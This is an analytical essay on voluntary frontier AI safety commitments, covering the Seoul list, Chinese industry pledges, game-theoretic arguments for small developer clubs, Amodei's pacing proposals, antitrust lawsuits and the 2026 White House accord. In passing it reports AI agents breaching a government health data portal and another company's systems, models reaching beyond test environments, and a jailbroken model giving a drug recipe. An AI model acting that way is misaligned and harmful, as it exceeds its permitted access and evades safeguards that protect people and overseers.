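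Signatories also affirm a list of existing good practices, separate from the eight paragraphs. These include internal and external red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), protection against insider threats, rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, and tools that let users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, welcomed the text because she thought it vital to get international agreement on "red lines". However, the companies agreed that each would set its own red lines and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. A company may also revise its approach later if it publishes its reasons. This flexibility probably made it easier to sign up 16 organisations from six countries, but it also means that they promised to follow the same procedure without agreeing on a common limit.

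### Recruiting Chinese developers

According to Singer, the people who drew up the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they had come to see support from China, the second frontier AI power, as critical. Only Zhipu signed. Singer wrote that the absence of the others was "not necessarily due to lack of interest" but gave no reason for it, and neither the organisers nor the companies seem to have explained it publicly. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, spoke at the time of "the crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", but that doesn't explain why his company signed and its rivals did not.

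Diplomacy may have affected whether Chinese companies signed. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the organisers invited China only to the ministerial meeting. The company commitments came out on the first day and the ministerial meeting was on the second, so a Chinese company that signed did so before its government took part in the summit.

Another possibility is that companies were waiting for a Chinese version. Singer describes a pattern in which China launches a domestic project shortly before it joins an international one. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. MiniMax and 01.AI fit this pattern, since they joined the Seoul list about six weeks after signing the China commitments. But 14 other companies signed the China commitments and have never joined the Seoul list.

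The red lines themselves may explain more. Singer suggests that Beijing could have seen them as too restrictive when it wanted to show that it was embracing AI. He offers this to explain why the China commitments put less weight on red lines, but it would also explain why companies that accepted the Chinese text did not sign the Seoul one. All three explanations are guesses, and more than one could be right.

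### Can one careless developer undo the care of the rest?

AI systems have already caused harm across borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. This supports the premise of the view, but it is a problem for the conclusion that as many developers as possible should sign. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments and every other text open to it, which suggests that signing does not necessarily prevent accidents.

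How much one careless developer undermines the others' efforts depends on the kind of harm. For accidents, each developer adds to the total risk. Suppose that each of the twelve leading developers counted earlier has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and that keeping the Seoul promises would halve it. (The 1% and the halving are invented.) If no developer kept the promises, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 11.4% a year. It would fall to 8.2% if the seven that have signed kept them, and to 5.8% if all twelve did. The five absentees therefore add substantially to the risk, but they don't cancel out the reduction from the other seven.

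The premise fits misuse of open-weight models better. If one developer publishes a model that can help people make a weapon, anyone can download it, so it hardly matters how carefully the other eleven guard theirs. Singer says an earlier DeepSeek model was easy to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards) and reportedly gave a user a recipe for methamphetamine. That harm is small, but a more capable model with equally weak safeguards could cause much greater harm.

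The Seoul list's main weakness is that five leading developers are missing from it, all of them Chinese and all publishers of open-weight models. The UK government said in 2024 that the signatories included "representation from the US and China". Zhipu's signature put China on the list, but it had no bearing on what Alibaba or DeepSeek might release. A commitment can therefore have signatories from many countries and still miss the developers that matter most for the risks from open-weight models.

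### Do companies accept costs more readily together?

A company that delays a model for three months of extra testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and would lose fewer if the rival delayed too. This is a sensible argument for having many developers sign, but it only works if they face similar costs and can see whether the others are keeping their commitments.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, so a strict company might have to hold back a model while a lenient one releases something just as dangerous, and both would be in compliance. It is also hard for companies to check on their rivals. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the published frameworks of twelve developers and found their commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them.

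The missing signatures make this worse. An American company whose customers could switch to a free Chinese model has little reason to think that its Chinese rival will wait. Some Chinese officials have expressed the same worry about competition. Ding Xuexiang, one of the country's top seven leaders, said in January 2025 that China "will not engage in reckless international competition", according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety group Concordia AI. But companies can't tell from a statement like this what their rivals will do. The Seoul text is too loose to be a good test of whether companies are more willing to act when their rivals accept the same burdens.

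### Does a shared text give governments something to build on?

The evidence for this premise is better. The day after the companies' announcement, governments agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help people build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed that statement. Only ten countries and the EU had signed the leaders' declaration the day before, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

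The Seoul text also seems to have influenced China. Singer thinks the Chinese commitments resemble the Seoul ones closely enough to suggest direct inspiration. If he is right, the Seoul text influenced 14 companies that never signed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that including senior Chinese figures in the earlier Bletchley summit helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, although one secondary to economic growth. A network of Chinese experts with international ties then set up a body to take part in global discussions of frontier risks.

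These cases support inviting people and publishing a text that others can copy, but they are weaker evidence for collecting signatures, since most of the Chinese companies made similar promises without signing at Seoul. Still, the organisers could hardly have known in advance who would copy the text and who would sign it, and asking for signatures was one way to bring it to companies' attention.

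### Signatories behind the frontier

A signature from a company behind the frontier has little immediate effect, because the Seoul text, read strictly, doesn't cover its models. Suppose ten more developers signed in the invented example above, each with a 0.01% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Even if signing halved their risk, the total annual risk would fall by only about 0.05 percentage points.

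Supporters of broad participation can reply that companies now behind the frontier may lead within months. Singer described DeepSeek as "previously little-known" in January 2025, just after it released one of the best open models in the world. Eight months earlier, few people would have made recruiting it a priority. A company may also be easier to persuade before it leads, because it isn't yet giving anything up.

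The record since 2024 partly supports this reply. Seven of the 16 original Seoul signatories are among the twelve leading developers of late 2026, and two of those seven, xAI and Zhipu, were still behind the leaders when they signed. A list restricted to the top few companies at the time would probably have left out both. But the other nine original signatories are not among the twelve, nor are any of the four that joined in February 2025, and even the longer list did not include DeepSeek.

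This seems a better argument for recruiting new signatories every few months than for starting with a long list. No company has joined the Seoul list since February 2025, so the organisers have not recruited Moonshot or Xiaomi, which have both advanced since then.

### Government efforts to widen the circle

Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would join at the Paris summit of February 2025 and publish safety frameworks alongside Western ones. Two joined just before it began. The governments made less progress. More than 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Concordia AI judged that the summit had failed to produce concrete safety protocols like those agreed at Bletchley and Seoul.

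The more important effort since then has been between the American and Chinese governments. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but little followed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and President Trump agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

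The two governments formally announced the dialogue during Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are otherwise similar. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and both promised another exchange by the end of November. Before that meeting, Bessent said the two sides would share good practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

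Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its controls on Chinese access to AI technology. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no military limits, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the dialogue by early December. The two leaders expected to meet again that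 month at the G20 summit in Miami.

According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the US and China allow. He still thought talking could help each government understand the risks. The incident channel could cover more developers than its modest description suggests. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Such a system in China would cover Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot whether or not they had signed anything at Seoul.

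## The view that a small group of leading developers should promise more

The organisers of the Seoul commitments got 16 signatures partly by letting each company set its own risk limits. Some people would rather have a handful of leading developers promise much more, even if no one else signs.

A commitment that every developer must accept can be no stricter than its least willing signatory will agree to. Suppose 20 developers are discussing how long to hold back a model that fails a safety test. The five leading developers would each accept three months if the other four did, but the remaining 15 would accept only one month. All 20 could then agree only to one month, although the five could agree to three among themselves. Leaving out the other 15 would reduce safety little if they are too far behind to build a dangerous model.

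Members of a small group can also watch each other more easily. A group of five has 10 pairs of companies, while a group of 20 has 190. Leading developers run similar tests and hire from one another, so they are better placed than most outsiders to notice when a rival cuts corners.

### Theories of treaties and clubs

Political scientists and economists worked out most of this argument while studying treaties and pollution. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that many treaties are easy to keep because they ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway. Treaties that ask for more give states more to gain by cheating, so they need more enforcement. The paper was a response to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties and concluded that enforcement matters little.

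*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three researchers, argues that an organisation that starts with the states most committed to its goals and admits others later can achieve deeper cooperation than one that admits everyone at the outset. A small group of AI developers could likewise set a demanding standard and admit others as they become willing to meet it.

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski treated voluntary environmental programmes as clubs in the economist's sense, meaning groups that give their members a benefit they can withhold from everyone else. A company that joins a green club pays to pollute less, which gives the public cleaner air, and gains a good reputation that would have cost more to build alone. Such a club can fail because meeting the standard costs more than the reputation is worth, so few companies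 join. It can also fail because members enjoy the reputation but ignore the standard, so Prakash and Potoski emphasised outside audits, public disclosure and penalties.

No world government can force states to keep a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties would hold together anyway, because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his models, many states sign only when cooperation achieves little more than they would achieve separately, which suggests that it is hard to make a commitment both broad and deep.

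Negotiators can improve the odds with a minimum participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough parties have joined. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer could take effect only after at least 11 parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, had ratified it.

### An example with five developers

In a simple example, five identical developers each decide whether to keep a promise to hold back risky models for extra testing. Keeping the promise lowers a developer's own payoff by 3 but raises every developer's payoff, including its own, by 1, because it makes a disaster that would hurt the whole industry less likely. The table shows each developer's payoff.

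| Developers honouring the promise | Result for each that honours it | Result for each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

A developer that keeps the promise alone gives up 3 and gets back 1, for a net loss of 2. If all five keep it, each gives up 3 and receives 5, for a net gain of 2. But if one of the five breaks it, that developer gives up nothing and still receives 4 from the others' restraint, which is 2 more than if it had kept the promise. A developer does better by 2 if it breaks the promise, whatever the others do, because it saves 3 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own restraint. If all five see this, nobody keeps the promise and everyone gets 0.

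This is a prisoner's dilemma. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) used the term for the position of the leading American developers in July.

The promise could include a clause that makes it binding only if at least four developers sign. If exactly four sign, each gains 1. If one of them then leaves, the promise lapses and everyone gets 0, including the one that left, so none of the four wants to leave.

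The fifth developer gets 4 by staying out and would get only 2 by joining. So the group stays at four, and each of the five would prefer to be the one outside. The clause can hold a group together once it exists, but it doesn't determine who has to join, so the developers could spend a long time waiting for one another to sign.

Requiring all five developers to take part would raise each one's gain to 2 and the total from 8 to 10, but it would make the threat behind the clause less believable. If one developer left, the other four would still gain 1 each by carrying on, so they would be tempted to waive the clause, and the leaver could expect to get 4. If the clause required only four and one of them left, the remaining three would not be tempted to waive it, because carrying on would earn them 0.

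### What the example assumes

Above all, the example assumes that the developers can see whether the others comply. The clause deters a member from leaving openly, but a member of the group of four could sign, secretly do nothing and get 3, while the other three each got 0 and thought they were getting 1. The clause deters this only if the others find out and treat the breach as a departure.

The example also leaves out competition from elsewhere. Suppose foreign developers, which have promised nothing, take customers from any company that holds back a model, and this raises the cost of the promise from 3 to 4.5. Each member of a group of four would then lose 0.5. All five would gain 0.5 each if they all promised, but the deal would fail if any one of them refused. A small group of American developers is therefore much easier to sustain if its members think Chinese rivals are too far behind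 to take their customers.

Real developers also disagree about the size of the benefit. A chief executive who thinks warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated will estimate the benefit as close to zero, and then no clause in the commitment will make signing worthwhile.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, sets out one of several proposed ways to make compliance visible. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would pause some of its work. The other developers would be told of the failure and pause similar work until adequate precautions were in place. In one version, a single auditor would test every participant's models, so rivals would not have to trust one another's results. No group of developers has adopted the scheme.

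An auditor can easily confirm that a company ran a test or delayed a release, but a limit on how fast companies use AI to build better AI would be much harder to check. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an article in The New Indian Express by the public policy professional Aditya Sinha, compares the problem to detecting nuclear tests. The 1963 test ban treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Sinha writes that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering questions about recipes. An evaluator working inside the company could tell the difference, so the problem arises mainly with rivals that refuse to admit one.

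### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to a permanent group of leading developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All six are American, and none is state-owned or state-backed. The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and similar business groups.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists three conditions for joining, none of which mentions nationality or ownership. A company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of commitment to safety (which includes acknowledging publicly that such models pose risks) and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

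The first condition is loose enough that a developer can be most of a year behind the leaders and still qualify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to include more organisations that could contribute. Mistral or one of the stronger Chinese developers might well meet this condition. Politics seems a likelier obstacle for the Chinese developers, because members share information about dangerous capabilities and security that American companies would hesitate to give them.

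The Frontier Model Forum lists workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on the security of AI systems and on safety frameworks. It also funds safety research and runs an information-sharing programme. This work is useful, but the Forum does not list checking whether members keep their promises. In Prakash and Potoski's terms, it has an entrance test and gives members some reputational benefit, but it lacks the audits and penalties that would stop them from neglecting their commitments after joining.

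That may be starting to change. In December 2026 the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to coordinate their work through the Forum and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both groups. The other two signatories, Nvidia and SpaceX, were not among the Forum's six members in 2024, and two of those members, Amazon and Microsoft, have not signed the accord.

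### The 2026 proposals to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that no single company or country could slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask for a pause or an immediate slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

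The employees therefore didn't directly ask foreign developers to do anything. They didn't specify which countries should take part or whether American companies should act first. Their request also doesn't commit their employers to anything.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic said it would do this whatever its rivals did.
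- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, with due attention to how hard it is to verify compliance.

The proposal for companies in democracies to coordinate is the purest form of the narrow-group view. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, describes how this might work. The companies could agree on checkpoints. For example, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain rate, its developer would need particular safety certifications before continuing development. The companies could also limit the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI.

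Under Amodei's proposal, a company in a democracy, such as Mistral or Cohere, could in principle join the group straight away, while Chinese developers would join later and through their government. Sinha reports that the essay set out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the aim as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

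This order fits the five-developer example, because the controls are meant to protect the lead that would let American developers slow down without losing customers. It also gives Chinese developers an obvious reason to be suspicious. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

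Sinha makes a related criticism using a model of a two-player race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, both players would rather pause but each fears that the other won't. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. Sinha thinks Amodei assumed the second outcome, and that in the model the way out of it is for the laggard to worry more about catastrophe. Restricting the laggard's supply of chips doesn't make it more worried. If he is right, sharing evidence about accidents with Chinese developers would do more for a future agreement than Amodei's essay suggests, and American companies could do this before any agreement exists.

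The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all backed Amodei within a day or so, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. None of them said how much they were willing to slow down, so they have agreed on the idea of a deeper promise without yet making one.

### Would a narrow group shut out competitors?

Three days after the essay appeared, US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both new regulations and an exemption from antitrust law were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. By October the administration was calling the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants'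 Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Smaller developers share this worry. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's co-founder, objected to rules that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" would write "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere has signed four of the six texts, so he doesn't seem to oppose commitments in general, but a narrower arrangement could leave him without a say in the rules.

The economic version of the charge is that leading companies want to raise their rivals' costs. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that a constraint Anthropic puts on itself becomes a competitive advantage only if the state imposes it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that established companies can bear burdens that would stifle new ones. Both are opinion pieces, but the mechanism is familiar and doesn't depend on bad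 faith, since Amodei could be sincere about the risks and still profit from the rules.

The five-developer example suggests a partial reply. A voluntary promise binds only those who make it, and in the example the developer that stays outside gains 4, while each member gains 1. If the only change is that some developers agree to go slower, customers move to those that have not signed, which new companies should welcome.

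But this reply fails if outsiders need something the group controls, such as a safety certificate that big customers require, or if a legislature turns the group's standard into law. AI Central, a newsletter, makes that complaint about the White House accord, whose signatories already had most of the safety teams and board oversight it calls for. The theory of clubs adds to the problem, because a club would struggle to attract members if it offered them nothing that outsiders couldn't also get.

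The design of the rules can reduce the harm. A regulatory framework that Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up would grow for years before the framework applied to it. The framework might apply sooner to Moonshot or Mistral, and companies of about that size are the most likely to threaten the leaders.

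Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling. With competition that strong, customers would have a lot to lose if the leaders stopped competing. But if newcomers can enter cheaply, a pact among five incumbents would have trouble keeping them out, at least without government help.

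Another, blunter objection is that the leaders don't need a pact. Sinha attributes to David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, the view that the top two developers can slow down whenever they like and that the threat of lawsuits already makes them careful. This view underrates how closely the two compete. Lawsuits also come after the damage. And in the Hugging Face incident, the agents attacked another company's systems, so OpenAI's customers had no particular reason to leave.

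### Would it break antitrust law?

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight think a court could treat a joint promise to slow down as a limit on output, in which case a safety justification would probably not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had told its members not to bid against each other on price and argued that cheap engineering endangers the public.

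The wording of an agreement could therefore matter a great deal. Holland & Knight contrast a pledge to slow down collectively with a pledge to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it leaves out the restraint that would make the group worth having. The minimum participation clause has a similar drawback, because it makes each company's promise depend on its rivals' promises, which is close to what lawyers mean by an agreement.

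Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Others doubt that the companies need one. The Indian Express reports that several antitrust experts thought existing doctrines already allowed coordination to prevent a catastrophe, and that some pointed to an earlier official statement permitting competitors to share information about cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

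These positions conflict less than they seem to. Sharing test results or warnings about an attack is probably already lawful, but an agreement by five rivals to release nothing for three months may not be. Supporters of a narrow group want one so that its members can make promises of that second kind.

On 18 September, before the government had decided, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in a federal court in northern California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They also claim that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when the other three leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and cite the employees'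 statement from July as an early sign of coordination.

The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but they argue that a joint decision to do so is illegal. Their claim would therefore not cover Anthropic's unilateral promise to admit evaluators. Their evidence looks weak, at least as reported, because a chief executive who posts that a rival is right has not obviously agreed to do anything. But a court that lets the case proceed could order the companies to hand over their private messages, which might contain more evidence of an agreement than the public ones, or less.

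By late October plaintiffs had filed more than one such suit, according to Crowell & Moring. No court appears to have ruled on the merits by early December, when the class actions were less than three months old. The firm also warns that the accord's signatories may create new antitrust problems by holding the regular meetings they have promised in order to set standards. The White House endorsed those meetings but has not announced an antitrust exemption for them. Ferguson, whose agency helps enforce antitrust law, is one of four officials leading the task force that now coordinates federal AI policy.

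## The view that developers should commit in their own countries

Most signatories have signed only one text, brokered in their own country or by the EU. Few people have defended this pattern as a principle, but the Chinese and American governments have both acted as though companies should make their promises at home. There is a reasonable case for doing so.

A government has more ways to press its own companies than foreign ones. It buys from them, can threaten them with legislation, and can call their executives back after a few months to ask what they have done. Companies can also tell their own government things they would not say in front of a rival power. When US officials met the signatories of the White House accord on 3 December 2026, they also talked about cryptography. According to CNA, the government assessed that AI companies' recent discoveries "do not present an immediate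 and widespread threat". The same conversation seems unlikely with Chinese officials in the room.

A national commitment can also fit local law and politics. Singer argues that an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if people can trace it to Chinese roots. In the United States, an administration that opposes regulation could still endorse a promise that companies made themselves.

Finally, companies that commit in their own countries do not have to accept a process run by a rival power. An American developer would struggle to explain to Congress why it had signed a text from an alliance guided by a Chinese ministry, and a Chinese developer may have similar trouble justifying its signature on a text from Britain and South Korea.

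A government that wants its companies to win may offer them easy terms. The Chinese and American texts give some idea of how serious this danger is.

### The China commitments

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance that issued the China commitments and oversees the alliance's secretariat, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). Yu Xiaohui is president of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance. Singer thinks the ministry's backing gives the commitments particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities.

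In the text from the China AI Industry Alliance, companies make six commitments:

- Organisation. They name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team to assess risks, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take appropriate safety measures when they release open-source models.
- Testing. Specialists attack each model before its release or update to find weaknesses. For large models, the tests concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
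- Data. Companies look for data poisoning (tampering with training data to change how a model behaves), encrypt operational data and stop models from revealing secrets or personal information.
- Infrastructure. They regularly simulate attacks on their own systems and prepare for security incidents, including by deciding who is responsible for what.
- Transparency. They disclose their safety measures and each model's abilities and limits, and warn the public of possible risks in documentation or service agreements.
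- Research. They study risks in new applications such as AI agents and robots, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and share what they find.

Much of this is ordinary corporate security. Singer notes that the Chinese provisions on data and infrastructure are more comprehensive than those agreed at Seoul. They should protect customers and make companies harder to hack, but they do little about a model that could help someone cause a disaster. The research commitment comes closest to addressing that risk, but it only commits companies to studying it.

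The preamble describes self-discipline as key to earning the trust of "the global community", which suggests that the alliance also had foreign readers in mind.

### The framework of July 2025

Yu presented a revised text on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another research centre under the ministry. The revision carried the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the network's main function was to represent China abroad and that it placed no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers. The network had no dedicated staff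 or budget, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025).

The first five commitments in the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* are almost the same as before. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent its misuse in high-risk settings. The seventh is new and commits companies to take part in international discussions, share their experience of identifying and preventing risks, and help narrow the gap between countries with and without access to AI.

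The 2024 version of the sixth commitment mentioned "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, but the 2025 version has no equivalent phrase in either Chinese or English. The revision that added frontier risks also removed the only reference to AI that people cannot control. The drafters don't seem to have explained the change, and they may simply have been shortening the text. But the omission fits what Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, heard at the same conference a year later. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), he writes that Chinese regulators still care most about controlling information. He thinks they are unlikely to take up proposals about loss of control, but might cooperate against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

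It isn't clear whether any company has signed the revised text. The published framework lists no signatories. CAICT said it would work with "signatory companies" to put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing, but it could well have meant the 17 that signed in December 2024. AI Frontiers says that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from a second round of commitments. Its absence would be a bad sign if there was a second round of signing, but would mean little if the framework was a plan for further work that companies had not yet been asked to sign. As of December 2026, the alliance does not appear to have published a longer list of signatories or another revision.

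CAICT also launched an Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models that July. Its partners included the British Standards Institution, the Chinese company Ant and a United Nations agency, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). A Chinese state body can evidently run a safety project at home with foreign partners, although none of these is a foreign developer.

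### Who wrote the White House accord

The idea for the 2026 White House accord came from a conversation at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before the signing. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced it to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg talked about AI regulation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who was sitting next to him. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles that the main companies could agree on before their next meeting with President Trump. He sent other executives a draft, and Huang helped persuade them.

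Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text before the White House lunch on 29 September, as Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*.

This is a poor example of a government pressing its own companies. One of the companies wrote the first draft, another recruited the signatories, and the president endorsed the result. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the companies promised less than they had publicly called for that month. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had already promised to admit outside evaluators. A government can use its influence over companies only if it wants something from them, and Trump had been resisting calls for new AI rules.

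### The four layers

Each signatory agreed to have four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in detail:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do, and their alignment (whether they behave as their developer intended), during training and deployment. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
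- An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from everyone involved.

The clause on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond a test environment (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

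Banks use a similar arrangement of managers, internal checkers and auditors. It works well for checking whether people follow a rule, but it can't make up for a rule that is too weak. Under the accord, each company designs its own controls, and the auditor checks that they work as the company intended. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They did agree to keep meeting to develop standards, so this could change.

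The text is only 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, according to AI Central. But the signatories end by declaring that their companies "are committed to doing this", which is a firm promise to do something rather loosely defined.

### Why Microsoft and Amazon did not sign

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch. So did Lisa Su of the chip company AMD and two executives from Palantir, according to the Hindustan Times. None of them signed. This is less surprising for AMD and Palantir, which don't train frontier models, though Nvidia signed and its main business is chips. Microsoft and Amazon do train large models, and neither appears to have given a public reason for not signing.

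Microsoft and Amazon are unlikely to object to voluntary promises in general, since both have signed most of the other texts. Haste may be part of the explanation. Only about a week passed between the state dinner and the signing, which is little time for legal review at a large company. They may also have worried about what "deploying" a frontier model means, because both sell access to models that other companies trained and might not want to be responsible for them. But Google also sells such access, and it signed. I put little weight on either explanation.

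Zuckerberg called the accord a start that "the whole industry could come to", so Microsoft and Amazon could still join. Neither had joined by the meeting on 3 December.

### The deadlines

The accord had no dates when the companies signed it. The White House announced some after the December meeting, and Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes its statement at greater length than most reports do. Together with CNA's account, it gives two sets of deadlines:

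| Date | What the signatories agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

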